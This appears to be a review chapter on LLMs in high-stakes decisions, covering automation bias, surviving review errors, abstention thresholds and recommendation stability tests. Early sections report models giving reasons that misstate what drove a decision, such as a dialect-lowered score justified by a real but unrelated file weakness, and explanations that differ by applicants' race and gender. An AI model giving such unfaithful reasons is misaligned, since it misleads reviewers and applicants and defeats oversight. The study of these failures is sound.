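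The result for flipped decisions is less surprising than it looks, because no accurate assessment of the qualifications can support passing a résumé that should be rejected. Either the stated reason contradicts the decision, which a reader may notice, or the model reports a missing qualification as present. In the second case, the reason and the decision agree, and a reader can find the error only by checking the résumé. All these figures come from attempts to interfere, so they don't show how often decisions and reasons diverge in ordinary use.

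A system can also give people unequal reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that rejects two applicants with identical qualifications. It tells the applicant with a typically white male name which experience is missing and recommends reconsidering once the gap is filled. It tells the applicant with a typically Black female name only that she does not appear to meet the requirements. An audit of the decisions would find no difference, even though only the first applicant has learned what to dispute.

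### Predicting a decision and explaining it

People also use LLMs to account for decisions that other people made. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three achievements that researchers often conflate. A model predicts decisions if it correctly forecasts what people will choose. It generates a rationale if it gives a coherent and plausible account of the choice. It explains the decision only if its account identifies what actually led to the choice, with evidence that rules out other plausible accounts.

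A model can predict decisions accurately and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Suppose it correctly predicts 90 per cent of a benefits panel's refusals and attributes them to thin medical evidence. If claimants without lawyers also tend to submit thin evidence, the panel may instead be responding to the absence of a lawyer. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need cases such as well-documented claims from people without lawyers.

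Some researchers hold that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps people understand or contest a decision. In high-stakes decisions, however, a rationale helps a claimant contest a refusal only if disproving the stated reason could change the result. Other researchers point out that people's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable too. Wang cites an experiment in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered, but concludes that human explanations need testing as well.

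### Legal reasoning and the pull of advocacy

Courts have to give reasons as well as results, so legal cases are a demanding test. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess each case and predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's in 22 cases.

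The model's predictions were right in 77 to 82 per cent of cases. A program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well, because the court had found a violation in 77 per cent of them. The model's reasoning still looked sound. It nearly always went through the four steps of the court's test and cited only paragraphs that existed. The students rated its coverage of the steps between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5 on average, depending on its instructions.

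Reasoning quality was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right, with a correlation of 0.08. Right predictions averaged 4.27 for coverage and wrong ones 4.20. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but these ratings would have been little help in spotting the wrong predictions. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the state's interference unlawful. That finding would have settled the case, but the model went on to the next step without reaching a firm conclusion.

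The written assessment was also only part of the model's output. On average, GPT-5.4 produced more hidden reasoning than visible text, and OpenAI charges for this reasoning but does not disclose it.

Raina and colleagues also had three other LLMs rate the assessments. These models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their ratings of coverage correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers therefore warn against letting LLMs replace human assessors. But the students' exact scores matched little more often than chance would predict, partly because nearly all were high, so some of the mismatch may come from noise in the human ratings.

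In their study of legal disputes, Suttle and Lillis mainly examined how far the quality of advocacy sways a model. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either result. Four LLMs of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge configurations, some of them the same model with different settings, then decided between pairs of arguments. Each advocate argued either side at random, so it should win half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. For advocates A and B, the measure is:

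persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If advocate A wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Average persuadability over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won, on average, between 58 and 70 per cent of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to more than 90 per cent of the time.

Some persuadability is desirable, because a fair judge must be open to good arguments. It is less clear whether the models responded to legal substance or to style. When an advocate faced a copy of itself, the version given the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight comparisons, which suggests that substance counts, though the gains were mostly small. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates rated it lowest. But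 the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so their opinions are not a firm standard. Suttle and Lillis did not run the same test on human judges, whom skilled advocates may also sway.

Low persuadability does not prove independent judgment. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable configuration, but reversing the order of the parties changed its decision in 58 per cent of trials. Given an argument for only one side, it abandoned its earlier view 82 per cent of the time. It probably resisted the stronger advocate because it could not distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one. Even the most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its decision in 11 per cent of trials when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that favoured the other.

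### What an unfaithful reason does to a decision

Suppose a housing officer receives an application with a score of 41 and a note that the applicant's previous addresses are inconsistent, but the dialect of the applicant's letter is what lowered the score. If the addresses are in fact consistent, anyone who checks them will find the error. If they are inconsistent, the note is true but unfaithful, and whether the decision is justified depends on what the officer does next. If the officer examines the addresses and finds that the rules require a refusal on that ground, the decision is justified because it rests on a fact and a rule, even though something else produced the score.

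If an officer refuses an applicant because of the score and copies the note into the file, the decision is unjustified. It was based on the applicant's dialect, but everyone who reads the file will believe it was based on the addresses. A manager who reviews the refusal will check the addresses and find the note accurate. The applicant may send proof of every address and then get another low score with a different plausible reason. A score alone would have done less harm, because the manager and the applicant could have seen that a reason was missing.

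An officer who checks every stated reason against the applicant's file can still miss bias, because most files contain some weakness. If a model lowers the scores of dialect speakers and then lists a real weakness from each of their files as the reason, the officer will confirm every reason. Other applicants with the same weaknesses may get homes because they scored higher and nobody looked for weaknesses in their files. To detect the unfairness, someone would have to compare applicants with the same weakness, or rewrite the dialect speakers' letters in standard English and score them again.

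## How people take over wrong or biased advice

Many people who work with automated advice do not check every stated reason against the file. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing a drug that a program wrongly recommended, and an error of omission by overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared.

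People can take over wrong advice through anchoring or through reduced checking. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or answer one sees. A teacher who would have given an essay 75 may settle on 65 after seeing the software's 58, even if she reads every word. With reduced checking, she skims the essay because the software has already marked it. Telling her to read carefully may stop the skimming, but her mark may still be too close to the software's. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about.

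Advice can also do more harm than good among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with advice from AI software that was not a language system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25 per cent to match the software's. This corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right one wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the estimates in those cases less accurate.

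### The errors that survive review

Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is then:

surviving errors = e × (1 − d)

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 machine-written summaries a year, 5 per cent of them contain a serious error, and caseworkers catch 80 per cent of these. Then 1 per cent of all summaries (0.05 × 0.20), or 100 a year, reach a decision with the error uncaught. The detection rate can also be estimated from error rates before and after review. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, which implies a detection rate of about 88 per cent. Such a high rate is plausible where the reviewer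 was present at the conversation and remembers it.

More errors can get through even when the error rate *e* falls, because *d* can fall at the same time. If the office buys a better system that halves *e* to 2.5 per cent, but caseworkers relax and catch only 40 per cent of the errors, 150 wrong summaries get through instead of 100. Fewer than 100 would get through only if caseworkers caught more than 60 per cent of the errors.

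It helps to split *d* into three steps:

d = P(check) × P(notice, if checked) × P(correct, if noticed)

If a caseworker checks 70 per cent of the faulty summaries, notices the error in 80 per cent of those and corrects 90 per cent of the errors she notices, she corrects only about 50 per cent of all the faulty summaries (*d*).

When errors are rare, the main effect is that people check less. If a check takes six minutes and 5 per cent of summaries are wrong, a caseworker who misses nothing finds one error for every two hours of checking. At 0.5 per cent, it takes her 20 hours. She will feel that most of that time is wasted, and her manager may think so too. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

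*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of expecting few errors, though with an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. Of the briefs the model reviewed, 30 per cent contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The share of wrong figures caught, *d* in the formula, thus fell from 100 to 25 per cent. The prompt had stated the costs of checking, so the result illustrates the economics of review better than human psychology.

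People are also less likely to check for errors that are hard to verify. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the system's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Omissions from a long file are seldom that easy to find, but invented details often are. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited the draft removed them, and the one who did not was the least experienced.

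### Wrong answers with convincing sources

People who check advice still miss plausible errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, an LLM system that retrieves and cites medical texts, and judged whether each cited passage supported it. After that, they could change their own answers.

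CORA helped overall. The share of right answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. But in 48 cases CORA contradicted a physician who was right, and the physicians kept their right answer in only 31 of them (64.6 per cent). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8 per cent) when they thought at least one did.

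A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Institutions often add citations to make answers easier to check, but here physicians may have relied on a citation that merely looked relevant instead of checking the answer. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, however, so the cause is uncertain. Physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The two groups were also very small.

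### A trial with corrupted advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group chose to use the recommendations.

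Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given corrupted advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with corrupted advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

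Wrong advice from a textbook or a colleague might have misled the physicians just as much. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so it cannot show that the physicians trusted the advice because it came from a machine. It also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether a system that is wrong half the time is worse than none. Whether the result counts as "automation bias" matters little to a hospital, because its patients suffer the same harm whoever gave the advice. A faulty system can also give the same wrong advice to many doctors at once.

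Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared advice from chatbots and people, but did not test wrong advice. Participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to a person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may therefore trust advisers without following their advice, at least on questions of values, where they already have their own views.

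### Biased advice in hiring

A reviewer can catch a wrong diagnosis in a single case but may miss bias, because each biased recommendation can look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct such bias. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 screening scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other people had rated the work histories of these four as similar in quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

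Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations. They based the moderate level of bias on how three real models ranked résumés. In the severe condition, the simulated recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows the results for eight well-paid occupations.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose two white candidates and one other |
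|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants chose the two groups about equally often. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched it almost exactly. They measurably resisted the advice only when it was severely biased, and even then about 90 per cent of shortlists favoured the recommended group. In eight low-paid occupations, the figure was about 85 per cent.

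Participants had to choose three people, so each shortlist of qualified candidates contained two from one group and one from the other. If 90 per cent of these shortlists include two white candidates, each white candidate has about a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others about 55 per cent. That is a large disadvantage for equally good applicants, but white candidates did not get 90 per cent of the places.

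Participants who thought little of the advice still followed it. Among those who rated it as poor, a white majority in well-paid jobs was 44.6 per cent less likely when the advice was severely biased against white candidates than when there was no advice. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 per cent when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3 per cent when equally severe bias ran against them. They may have recognised the familiar bias as prejudice and missed the unfamiliar one.

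Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how strongly they associated racial groups with high or low status. For well-paid jobs, taking the test first appeared to raise the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13 per cent. This is only a trend, because none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test before choosing and people who took it afterwards was significant. Scores did not predict anyone's choices, so if taking the test helped, it may simply have reminded people of stereotypes.

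By simulating the advice, Wilson and colleagues could control its bias exactly, but their setup made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without passing over a better applicant. Participants also saw only a few recommendations, faced no consequences for a bad choice and mostly had little or no hiring experience. The experiment shows that people follow biased advice when they have no strong reason to choose otherwise, but not that they would follow it against clear evidence in a résumé.

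Recruiters in Denmark behaved differently. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a matching algorithm, not a chatbot, recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through the list before searching the database themselves, or ignore it. The database hid names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers divided women's rate of selection by men's, so a value of 1 means parity:

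| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (top of its list) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

The recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group of candidates than the one at the top of it, so they did not simply adopt its bias. For their vacancies, the ratio was 0.710 at the top of the list, 0.791 among the candidates they contacted from it, and 0.876 among those they found afterwards by searching. The ratio was also higher among candidates who received closer attention, rising from those the recruiters only saw to those whose CVs they opened and then to those they contacted.

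The study was not randomised. Recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, partly by industry and by how difficult they thought the job was, so the advantage of 0.854 over 0.813 may come from the jobs rather than from combining human and machine. The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is better evidence of correction because both figures are for the same vacancies. Even so, the ratio compares everyone in the database and does not account for how well each person fitted the job.

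The Danish recruiters could find candidates the algorithm had not suggested, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had only five résumés and four minutes. Reviewers with no other material are in an even weaker position if the system has also shaped the criteria. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but generative AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, write the interview questions and scoring guides, or summarise the interviews. If a model wrongly lists a degree as a requirement, a recruiter who follows the list will apply that error to every applicant.

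### What explanations do

Explanations might help reviewers by showing where the system's reasoning fails. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone, and three received GPT-4's advice in different formats. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong. The figures are ranges because the rate varied with whether the accompanying explanation was right.

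| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, most radiologists still followed it. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was lower on the list. The list was meant to resemble good clinical practice, in which doctors keep several possibilities in mind.

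Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in part. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's answers and explanations were right, but not when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have changed the result. A hospital can reasonably prefer the step-by-step format to the ranked list, but it should not count on the reasoning to expose mistakes.

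### Advice in ordinary clinics

Experiments with planted errors create the conditions in which over-reliance does harm, but Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary use in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in two Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it.

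If the specialists had copied the chatbot, their notes on patients who had used it should have differed from their notes on patients who had not. A classifier could distinguish the two sets only a little better than chance, with an F1 score (which combines how many cases it found and how many of its findings were right) of 0.57. The notes also did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment when each was compared separately.

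This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about whether specialists accept rare errors, because a specialist who accepted one wrong diagnosis in 50 would barely change the overall pattern of the notes. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7 per cent of cases, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. High agreement may mean both were right. Measuring *d* would require knowing when the chatbot was wrong and what the specialist did next.

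The wider evidence is also limited. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors using AI and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Most of the experiments used models that make more mistakes than current ones. Better models reduce *e*, but we cannot infer from this how *d* changes.

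### When a reviewer corrects the system

The results of Chanda and colleagues make it possible to calculate *d* for the whole experiment. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so *e* was 12.5 per cent. In 48 of the 92, the physician had started with the right answer, and 31 kept it. In the other 44, the physician had started with a wrong answer, and none ended with the right one. So *d* was 31 out of 92, or 34 per cent, and the surviving errors were:

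0.125 × (1 − 0.337) ≈ 0.083

A reviewer has to be able to do the task as well as read the output carefully, because people who cannot work out the right answer themselves are unlikely to correct a wrong one. This is a problem for institutions that buy a system because they lack experts.

Review can also fail because people reject good advice, which the formula leaves out. In the same experiment, physicians gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right and 61 where it was wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, found something similar among caseworkers answering questions about benefit eligibility. Alone, the caseworkers were right 49 per cent of the time. With help from a chatbot that was 96 to 100 per cent accurate, they improved by 27 points but remained about 20 points below the chatbot. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with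 access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, doctors without it 74, and GPT-4 alone 92. An essay reported by Medical Economics attributes part of this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. A general warning to distrust the system could therefore raise *d* and still lead to more wrong decisions.

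Reviewers need a way to tell good advice from bad in the case at hand. The physicians did this well when they saw that CORA's citations did not support its answer, and the Danish recruiters could compare the list with candidates they found themselves. Both groups had evidence that did not depend on the system's conclusion. Reviewers also need enough time, since a person with 15 seconds per report can notice an odd diagnosis but cannot reconstruct a patient's history. Changes to the review process can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they were given cues about each recommendation's likely accuracy.

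Reviewers need to be able to act easily on the errors they notice. A caseworker who must justify departing from a score, but not agreeing with it, has a reason to let doubtful cases pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An institution therefore cannot determine its own *d* from an accuracy rate measured on the model alone, or on reviewers in another office.

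## Safeguards in the workflow

Reviewers miss some errors even when they have time and expertise, so institutions need other safeguards. Some of these reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer, and others catch errors once the system is in use.

### Narrowing the task

To reduce omissions, an institution can list the facts its decision depends on and ask only for those, instead of requesting a general summary. For the woman applying for a disability benefit, the list might include how far she can walk, how often she stops and how she is the next day. If the last entry is empty, the caseworker can see that something is missing.

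Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested model-written summaries of the records of heart failure patients at a Boston hospital. Clinical experts listed the items a doctor needs when admitting such a patient. A model extracted those items from earlier notes and then wrote a summary from the extracts. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, with the summary for some patients and without it for others. With the summary, they averaged 9.45 minutes per patient and got 86.7 per cent of answers right, compared with 10.30 minutes and 88.1 per cent using the records alone. Neither difference was significant, though seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time.

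The study did not compare the fixed list with an ordinary summary, so it cannot show that the list reduced omissions. A fixed list also omits, in every file, whatever its designers did not think of. The list should also include dates. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes summaries that presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as current ones. Adding sample summaries to the prompt made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

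### Linking statements to their sources

Links from a summary to its sources help reviewers find fabricated or distorted statements. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) reports a test of a system in which a doctor clicks on a sentence in the summary and the original note opens with the matching sentence highlighted. The 46 clinicians who tried it on invented records gave it an average of 86 out of 100 for usability. The study, which has a co-author from the company Abstractive Health, did not measure whether the links helped clinicians catch more errors.

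The software finds the matching sentence by scoring how similar two sentences are, and labels the match "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. But similar sentences can have opposite meanings. "The next day I can get out of bed" differs from the woman's real statement by one word, so the software might well label it "verified".

A stricter safeguard is to require an exact quotation from the source. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes applying this check to every claim containing a figure in the paper's own evaluation criteria. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, although the author had read the sources and was under no deadline. One contradicted its source, and four overstated the evidence.

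A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a transcript, but someone still has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim. People tend to check this selectively, as 12 academic peer reviewers reported in interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026). An office could therefore require reviewers to open the source of any statement that would change the decision, and let them choose which other sources to check.

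### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can pass a question to a person instead of guessing. This idea is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for when a classifier should reject a case, given the costs of errors and rejections. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

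coverage = answers given / questions asked

risk = wrong answers / answers given

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 questions. Its software gives each draft answer a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the office withholds drafts that score below a threshold. In the last two columns, each right answer earns one point, each wrong answer loses 9 or 19 points, and each withheld answer counts as zero.

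| Threshold | Answers given (coverage) | Wrong answers (risk) | Passed to staff | Points if an error costs 9 | Points if an error costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 114 (11.4%) | 0 | −140 | −1,280 |
| 0.70 | 900 (90%) | 69 (7.7%) | 100 | 210 | −480 |
| 0.85 | 700 (70%) | 29 (4.1%) | 300 | 410 | 120 |
| 0.95 | 400 (40%) | 8 (2.0%) | 600 | 320 | 240 |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 prevents 21 wrong answers but gives staff another 300 questions, 279 of which (93 per cent) the software would have got right. The scoring follows a formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), under which answering is worthwhile only if the share of right answers exceeds a chosen level. Here that level is 90 per cent if the penalty for an error is 9 points and 95 per cent if it is 19, so raising the threshold is worthwhile only with the larger penalty.

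A low error rate means little unless we also know what share of questions the model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5 per cent of questions with 99 per cent accuracy and one that answers 80 per cent with 90 per cent accuracy. The second model might be just as accurate as the first if it gave only its most confident 5 per cent of answers.

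Developers can also train a model to decline questions, but this largely fixes the share of questions it answers. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to their answers. When answering the same share of questions, these models had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train models to decline. A threshold outside the model also lets an office set a stricter standard for answers about eligibility than for answers about opening hours.

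Confidence thresholds work only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that having a small model check its own answers, instead of using a simpler score, cut the error rate among the 80 per cent of questions it answered from 36.9 to 27.1 per cent on one test. On another, the rate fell only from 44.4 to 39.5 per cent. An office can set the threshold using past cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a method that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the past ones.

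Giving a model the option to decline is not enough. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

Declining to decide can also waste information when one more fact would settle the matter. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a doctor. They presented each of 50 invented patients with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence revealed, which made 200 situations. The models chose different actions in 137 of them. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact half the time even when all the evidence had been revealed.

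Yang and Wu also compared these results with Qwen's results when it could only decide or abstain. Adding the option to ask prevented 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, but it also lost 43 of its 105 right ones. Qwen made about as many new errors in other situations as it avoided, so the overall share of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. The option to ask doesn't make a system safer unless the model can tell when to use it.

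A model that passes uncertain cases to staff may pass on more from some groups, because it is often less certain about people who are rare in its training data. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that these people may wait longer and depend more on the individual official. They prefer to show the reviewer every prediction, with a yellow flag on uncertain ones. They argue that this is easier to defend under British equality law, but say it is unclear whether it improves decisions. The reviewer also still sees predictions that may be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could deliberately use uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it would rather not serve. Publishing waiting times and referral rates for each group would make both unequal delays and this kind of abuse easier to detect.

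### Testing a recommendation for stability

An office cannot calculate risk for questions that have no right answer, but it can use the stability tests designed by Vardi and Sedoc. They define a recommendation's epistemic warrant as the range of situations in which it has support. Nobody can observe this range directly, so they estimate it with a reliance certificate, which records whether a model's choice passes four tiers of tests. The examples in the table use the hypothetical question of whether it is better to phone or write to benefit claimants about a missing document.

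| Tier | What the tester changes | Example | Level assigned if the choice first flips here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten times | No warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| T2 | The setting, to a narrower one | Claimants who are deaf | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | The setting, to a wider or related one | Anyone who deals with the council | Basic warrant |

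A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets strong warrant. A violation is any answer that implies a different preference from the model's first one. If the model first prefers phoning and then says that writing is worse, the two answers agree. A single violation fails a tier, and good results in later tiers cannot make up for it. With *n* for the number of tests in a tier and *v* for the number of violations, the certificate is:

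C = ((n₀, v₀), (n₁, v₁), (n₂, v₂), (n₃, v₃))

A result of ((10, 0), (4, 0), (8, 1), (8, 3)), where each pair gives the number of queries and the number of violations, means conditional warrant. If the violation in T2 came from the question about deaf claimants, the caseworker knows to check whether the claimant is deaf before following the advice. A certificate takes about 31 queries: one for the first choice, ten repeats, about four rewordings, and eight changes of setting in each of T2 and T3. Another model writes the variations.

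The table shows the results for the 100 everyday questions.

| Model | No warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

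To check whether certificates measure what they should, Vardi and Sedoc prepared 40 more questions, ten for each level of warrant. Experts wrote the questions or confirmed their levels in advance. For all six models tested, the average certificate never fell as the experts' level rose, and the upward trend was significant for five. Individual certificates were less reliable, matching the experts' level exactly for 30 per cent of questions with GPT-4.1 nano and 60 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, when chance would give 25 per cent.

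The other main evidence is the link between warrant and agreement among people. The rewordings in T1 contributed most to this link. The wider settings in T3 added nothing significant for any model, though few recommendations failed at that tier. Agreement among people is also an imperfect standard. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, but both Claude models' answers got strong warrant and may have been better informed than the people's.

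A certificate cannot show that a recommendation is right, and a consistently biased choice could get strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc also note that a stubborn model could get strong warrant for everything, so they suggest trying a model on varied questions before using it.

A generic set of variations may also leave out situations such as the deaf claimant's, and missing tests can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. Staff who know the work should add their own variations. Even T0 can miss an unstable choice, since one that flips one time in ten will pass ten repeats about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

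The method so far covers only choices between two options, and Vardi and Sedoc did not test whether people who see certificates make better decisions. They say a certificate may be enough for a minor, reversible decision but not for a serious one. In high-stakes decisions, certificates are probably most useful for ruling out unstable advice and showing the reviewer which facts the advice depends on.

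### Human review that can change the result

Reviewers who record their own judgment before they see the system's advice have something to compare it with, and the office has a record of every change of mind. This makes anchoring less likely but does not prevent reviewers from giving in to wrong advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the system contradicted them. Answering first also requires reviewers to do the whole task, which takes up the time the system was supposed to save. An office could recover some of that time by requiring this step only for a random sample of files and for those where the system recommends refusal.

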